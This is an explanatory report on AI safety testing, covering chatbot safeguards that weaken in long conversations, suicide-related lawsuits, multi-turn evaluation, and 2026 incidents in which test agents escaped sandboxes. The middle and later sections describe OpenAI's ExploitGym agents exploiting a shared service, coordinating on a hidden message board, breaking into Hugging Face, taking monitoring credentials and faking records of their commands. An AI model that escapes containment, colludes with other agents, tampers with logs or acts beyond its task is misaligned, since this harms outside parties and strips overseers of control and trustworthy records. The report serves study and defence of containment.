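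This is a good reason not to equate a plan with an attack, but it does not make the plan unimportant. Suppose that of the people who want to carry out some attack, 20% can make a workable plan, 10% of those obtain the materials, and 30% of those are not stopped in time. The chance of an attack per person is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006

If chatbots raise the first figure to 80% and change nothing else, the chance becomes 0.024. Most people would still fail, but there would be four times as many attacks. If nearly everyone could already make a plan from public sources, the increase would be small. So the "one step" argument depends on the baseline, which GAO didn't measure.

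The later steps may also get easier. Walsh compares a chatbot to a travel agent that can plan a holiday, and expects AI agents to be able to book it as well. Safeguards that now check only text would then have to check purchases and messages too.

GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products, not a federal agency. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing and may seek stricter safety testing.

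### When the user is not an attacker

A person in distress can run into the same weaknesses without looking for them. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

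Even a constant error rate would be a problem. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is seriously wrong. A test with single messages would report 99.9% safe replies, but the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation of 300 is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If the error rate also rises to 1 in 100 after the first hundred replies, the chance is about 88%. A test that stops after one message cannot detect that rise.

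The same month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that the company's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in its court response that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits against the company, some over suicides, followed in November 2025.

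These are the two sides' claims, but their numbers do not contradict each other. A test that scored each reply separately would count 100 referrals to a crisis line as 100 successes. If the parents are right, the detector also worked, but no action followed once it had detected the danger. To validate this safeguard, testers would have to follow a simulated case from the first flagged message until a person responds, and record how long that takes.

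OpenAI has since added some of these links. From September 2025, parents could connect their account to a teenager's and receive a notice if trained reviewers saw signs of acute distress. This protects only teenagers whose parents have set it up. It should also be judged on ethical grounds, because a false alarm reveals a private conversation, and some parents contribute to their teenager's distress.

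*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But the company estimated that 0.15% of its users each week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that autumn. Even if only 1% of them received a harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

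### Testing the whole conversation

In a paper of 13 November 2026 on the limits of current safety evaluations, Anthropic argued, according to Business Standard, that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score, but it would also turn away people who need a kind answer and directions to human help.

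Judging prompts one at a time can also miss harm. In the paper's example, a user seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they point to a romance scam.

Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The conversation can then develop differently each time, unlike with a fixed list of prompts or a replay. The tested model fails if it gives any inappropriate reply. This is the right rule for severe harm, since one bad answer can cause it, but it makes the score depend on the conversation's length. A model that gives 1 bad reply in 1,000 would fail about 2% of conversations with 20 replies and 26% of those with 300. Two companies' results are therefore comparable only if their test conversations are equally long. Few tests are likely to run for as many messages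 as the conversations in the lawsuits.

The paper also recommends that developers count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and that they involve specialists such as psychologists and biologists in deciding what a good answer would be. It recommends new test questions because a model may have learned to recognise old ones during training.

Companies increasingly use another language model as a judge to grade the thousands of long conversations that these tests produce. Such judges can miss harmful information and give higher scores to long answers and to models from their own company. For example, a judge may pass an answer because it starts with a warning, even though harmful information follows. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, a measured failure rate of 1% means a real rate of 2%. Developers can correct for this by having people grade a random sample of conversations,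 including some that the judge passed.

Human grading is also imperfect. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade the same responses on mental health, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The attacks used in a test matter as much as the grading. The UK AI Security Institute found in November 2026 that a monitor's measured miss rate depended heavily on how well testers had prepared their attacks.

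## The 2026 AI cyber tests that reached real systems

The safeguards on a hosted model also hide how dangerous it could be without them, so developers switch them off for some tests. OpenAI did this in July 2026 while measuring how well its models could hack. AI agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests, and Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute also had incidents.

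### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but a classifier blocks nine in ten of its successful attempts. With the classifier on, the model scores 6%. As with gpt-oss's refusals, the low score doesn't show what the model could do if someone found a jailbreak or stole the weights. The developer needs the 60% figure to decide how strong the classifier has to be.

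With refusals and classifiers off, the main safety mechanism left is containment, the isolation that keeps the system from affecting anything outside the test.

Testers who turn off classifiers, because blocked answers change the score, can still run a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts a person. Such a monitor doesn't affect the score. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors did not run on the tests that went wrong.

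### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But the agents needed to install software, so every sandbox could reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared service and used it to exchange messages and get online. This was a common-cause failure, because one service weakened the isolation of every sandbox.

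METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found the improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

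The tasks helped to cause this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

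METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune had reported in July that they were looking for answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

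Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but a system can be unsafe without intending harm. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board before the attack joined in. A developer could not rely on the model's own restraint for containment.

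### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the July incident do not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research environment | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
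| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A tool raises an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
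| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | It informs Hugging Face and tells the public the next day |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The company had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

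OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after the first data leaked from Hugging Face, and it concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not also intruded there, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The restart on 7 July seems the worst mistake. Staff had just found that agents had taken over the shared service. They closed the routes they knew about, but didn't find out why the agents had attacked it or whether others would do the same. Agents got back online through a different flaw by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Waymo's first school-bus update had a similar weakness, because it could have removed only one cause of the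 violations.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them very long. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch.

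The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not include whether its safeguards were effective or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

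This was still far more access than outsiders usually get, and the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. But it is not equivalent to the NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash, because Uber did not choose what the NTSB could ask. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes. Such investigations could take months.

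### Broken, missing and open boundaries

News reports often describe all the 2026 incidents as escapes. In fact only some of the agents had a working boundary to get past.

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's testers relied on one that was not there. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Claude models hacked three companies during tests without the monitoring and classifiers that protect the public versions. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that these evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

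The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, or about 8% (with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 14%), the agents took a total of 19 actions that the institute had not authorized. If other runs were like these, a series of 50 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one such action. Testers who allow internet access should therefore plan for unauthorized actions.

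| State of the boundary | Case | What testers most need |
|---|---|---|
| In place, but agents broke through | OpenAI | Attempts to break out before the test, and several independent layers |
| Not in place | Anthropic | A check of the connection before every run |
| Open by design | UK AI Security Institute | Strict limits on what agents can do online, and live monitoring |

The Meta and Google cases both involved Irregular, a firm that carries out such tests. According to Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has described incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Using an outside firm adds the risk that the developer and the firm each assume the other has checked the isolation. Their contract should specify who checks it, and the other party should see the result before the test begins.

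### How to validate containment

A sandbox may be connected to a network even when its settings file lists it as offline. Testers can check by having a harmless program inside the sandbox try to contact an outside computer they control, then looking at that computer's records. This takes minutes and would catch a simple misconfiguration.

Checking that a sandbox has no direct internet connection would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandboxes had none. Testers also have to list every service a sandbox can reach, then everything those services can reach, and continue until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, the isolation depends on the security of each service along that route.

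The next step is to assume that the system will try the boundary. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out during its run. A trial with 100 agents would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. But in a test with 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

and one may be enough if it can tell the others how. To keep the chance of any escape below 5%, the rate per agent would have to be below about 1 in 400,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1.2 million trial runs without an escape. Waiting for ordinary agents to get out is therefore hopeless as a test, and testers have to set strong models the task of breaking out.

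OpenAI now does this kind of red-teaming. Its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, has sections on agents escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet and communicating between isolated tasks, so even the strengthened environment apparently had weaknesses. The red-teaming also needs careful containment, because it deliberately directs a strong model to look for ways through the boundary.

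Detection has to be independent of the system under test. On 19 July, agents gained access to 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to stop the tool from detecting what they do.

The agents' records were not fully reliable either. METR found at least 96 records, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. These attempts were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI reported the same day that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping a second record of network traffic on equipment that agents cannot reach.

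Monitoring only helps if somebody acts on it. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents accessed the 956 secrets before then. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is a sensible default because a paused test, unlike a robotaxi stopped in a live lane, doesn't block anyone, although false alarms waste computing time and cause delays.

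A stop procedure should also work if nobody answers the alert, and OpenAI is developing automatic shutdown for that case. Staff can test the procedure by staging an alert, leaving it unanswered and timing how long every agent takes to stop. They also need a complete list of copies. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but they found and stopped another version on 29 July. Stopping the agents does not remove programs they have left on other people's computers, so the drill has to cover removing those too.

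Finally, testers should know whom to warn. Hugging Face spent at least four days investigating an attacker it could not identify. It hosted material related to the evaluation, so OpenAI could have listed it beforehand as a likely target and agreed on an emergency contact with it. Testers could then send a short warning after any suspected escape, with the times and network addresses involved, even before they know whether the agents did any damage.

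OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result has the same weakness as Uber's and Cruise's simulations of their own crashes.

### Pauses and restarts

After the attack, OpenAI stopped work with the research model and blocked ExploitGym. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI let other work resume case by case, and that the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

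OpenAI had another escape about three weeks later. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The August improvements had therefore not fully solved the problem, although OpenAI had tested them and had good reason to be careful.

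By November, OpenAI had changed its approach more fundamentally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. Training offline makes some tasks less realistic, but it removes many routes that staff would otherwise have to defend. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

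These are mostly OpenAI's own rules, which it can change. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and would support state laws in the meantime. A requirement to report containment failures would be a useful part of such a law, because otherwise the public learns of them only when a company or a victim chooses to disclose them.

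### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which the UN's draft rules would require for automated cars. A safety case normally supports a decision to deploy a system. The 2026 incidents show why an AI developer may need one much earlier, since the research model was never deployed.

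OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because the behaviour of models at each new level of ability is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

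The top claim in a safety case for a cyber test might be that no agent will harm anyone outside the test. It would rest on narrower claims, each with its own evidence, such as that agents cannot reach the internet and that staff can stop every copy within an hour. The main benefit is that everybody can see which observations would prove the argument wrong. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw that an agent had reached the internet despite the restrictions. Under a safety case, that would have contradicted a written claim, and the tests and training runs that relied on that claim would have had to stop until someone repaired the argument.

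This works only if someone has the authority to stop the work and is willing to use it. Otherwise, the company would both write and judge the argument, and it would lose out by rejecting it. OpenAI has an internal advisory group and a board committee that oversee safety, but an outside reviewer with access to the evidence would be more convincing.

### Are these tests too dangerous to run?

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that running models with cyber safeguards off and too little red-teaming was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents". OpenAI's test also raises an ethical objection, because Hugging Face bore the risk without agreeing to it, much as pedestrians in Tempe bore the risk of Uber's test.

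A further problem with cyber tests is that they measure the same ability a model would use to escape its sandbox. Each new model therefore makes the test more dangerous unless the containment also improves. Biology tests mostly avoid this problem because knowing more about viruses does little to help a model escape.

The case for testing is that models have these abilities whether or not anyone measures them. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If nobody tested them, criminals or unlucky customers would discover what they can do. Developers who test still miss things, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its pre-release tests did not cover and that appeared only when staff began using a long-running model. An investigator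 of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

The tests seem worth running, but not the way OpenAI ran them in July. Much of what made that test dangerous added little to the measurement. OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning, launched fewer of them at once and given them software from a service with no route to the internet. Removing every unsolved task would go too far, because testers need such tasks to see when a new model can do something no earlier one could. It would be better to let agents report that a task looks impossible and give them credit when they are right, which OpenAI now plans to do in training.

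Stopping the tests would not remove the danger, because the agents that first got online in May were in training runs, not capability tests. A developer that cannot contain a model well enough to test it cannot train it safely either, so the argument against testing such a model is also an argument for pausing its training.
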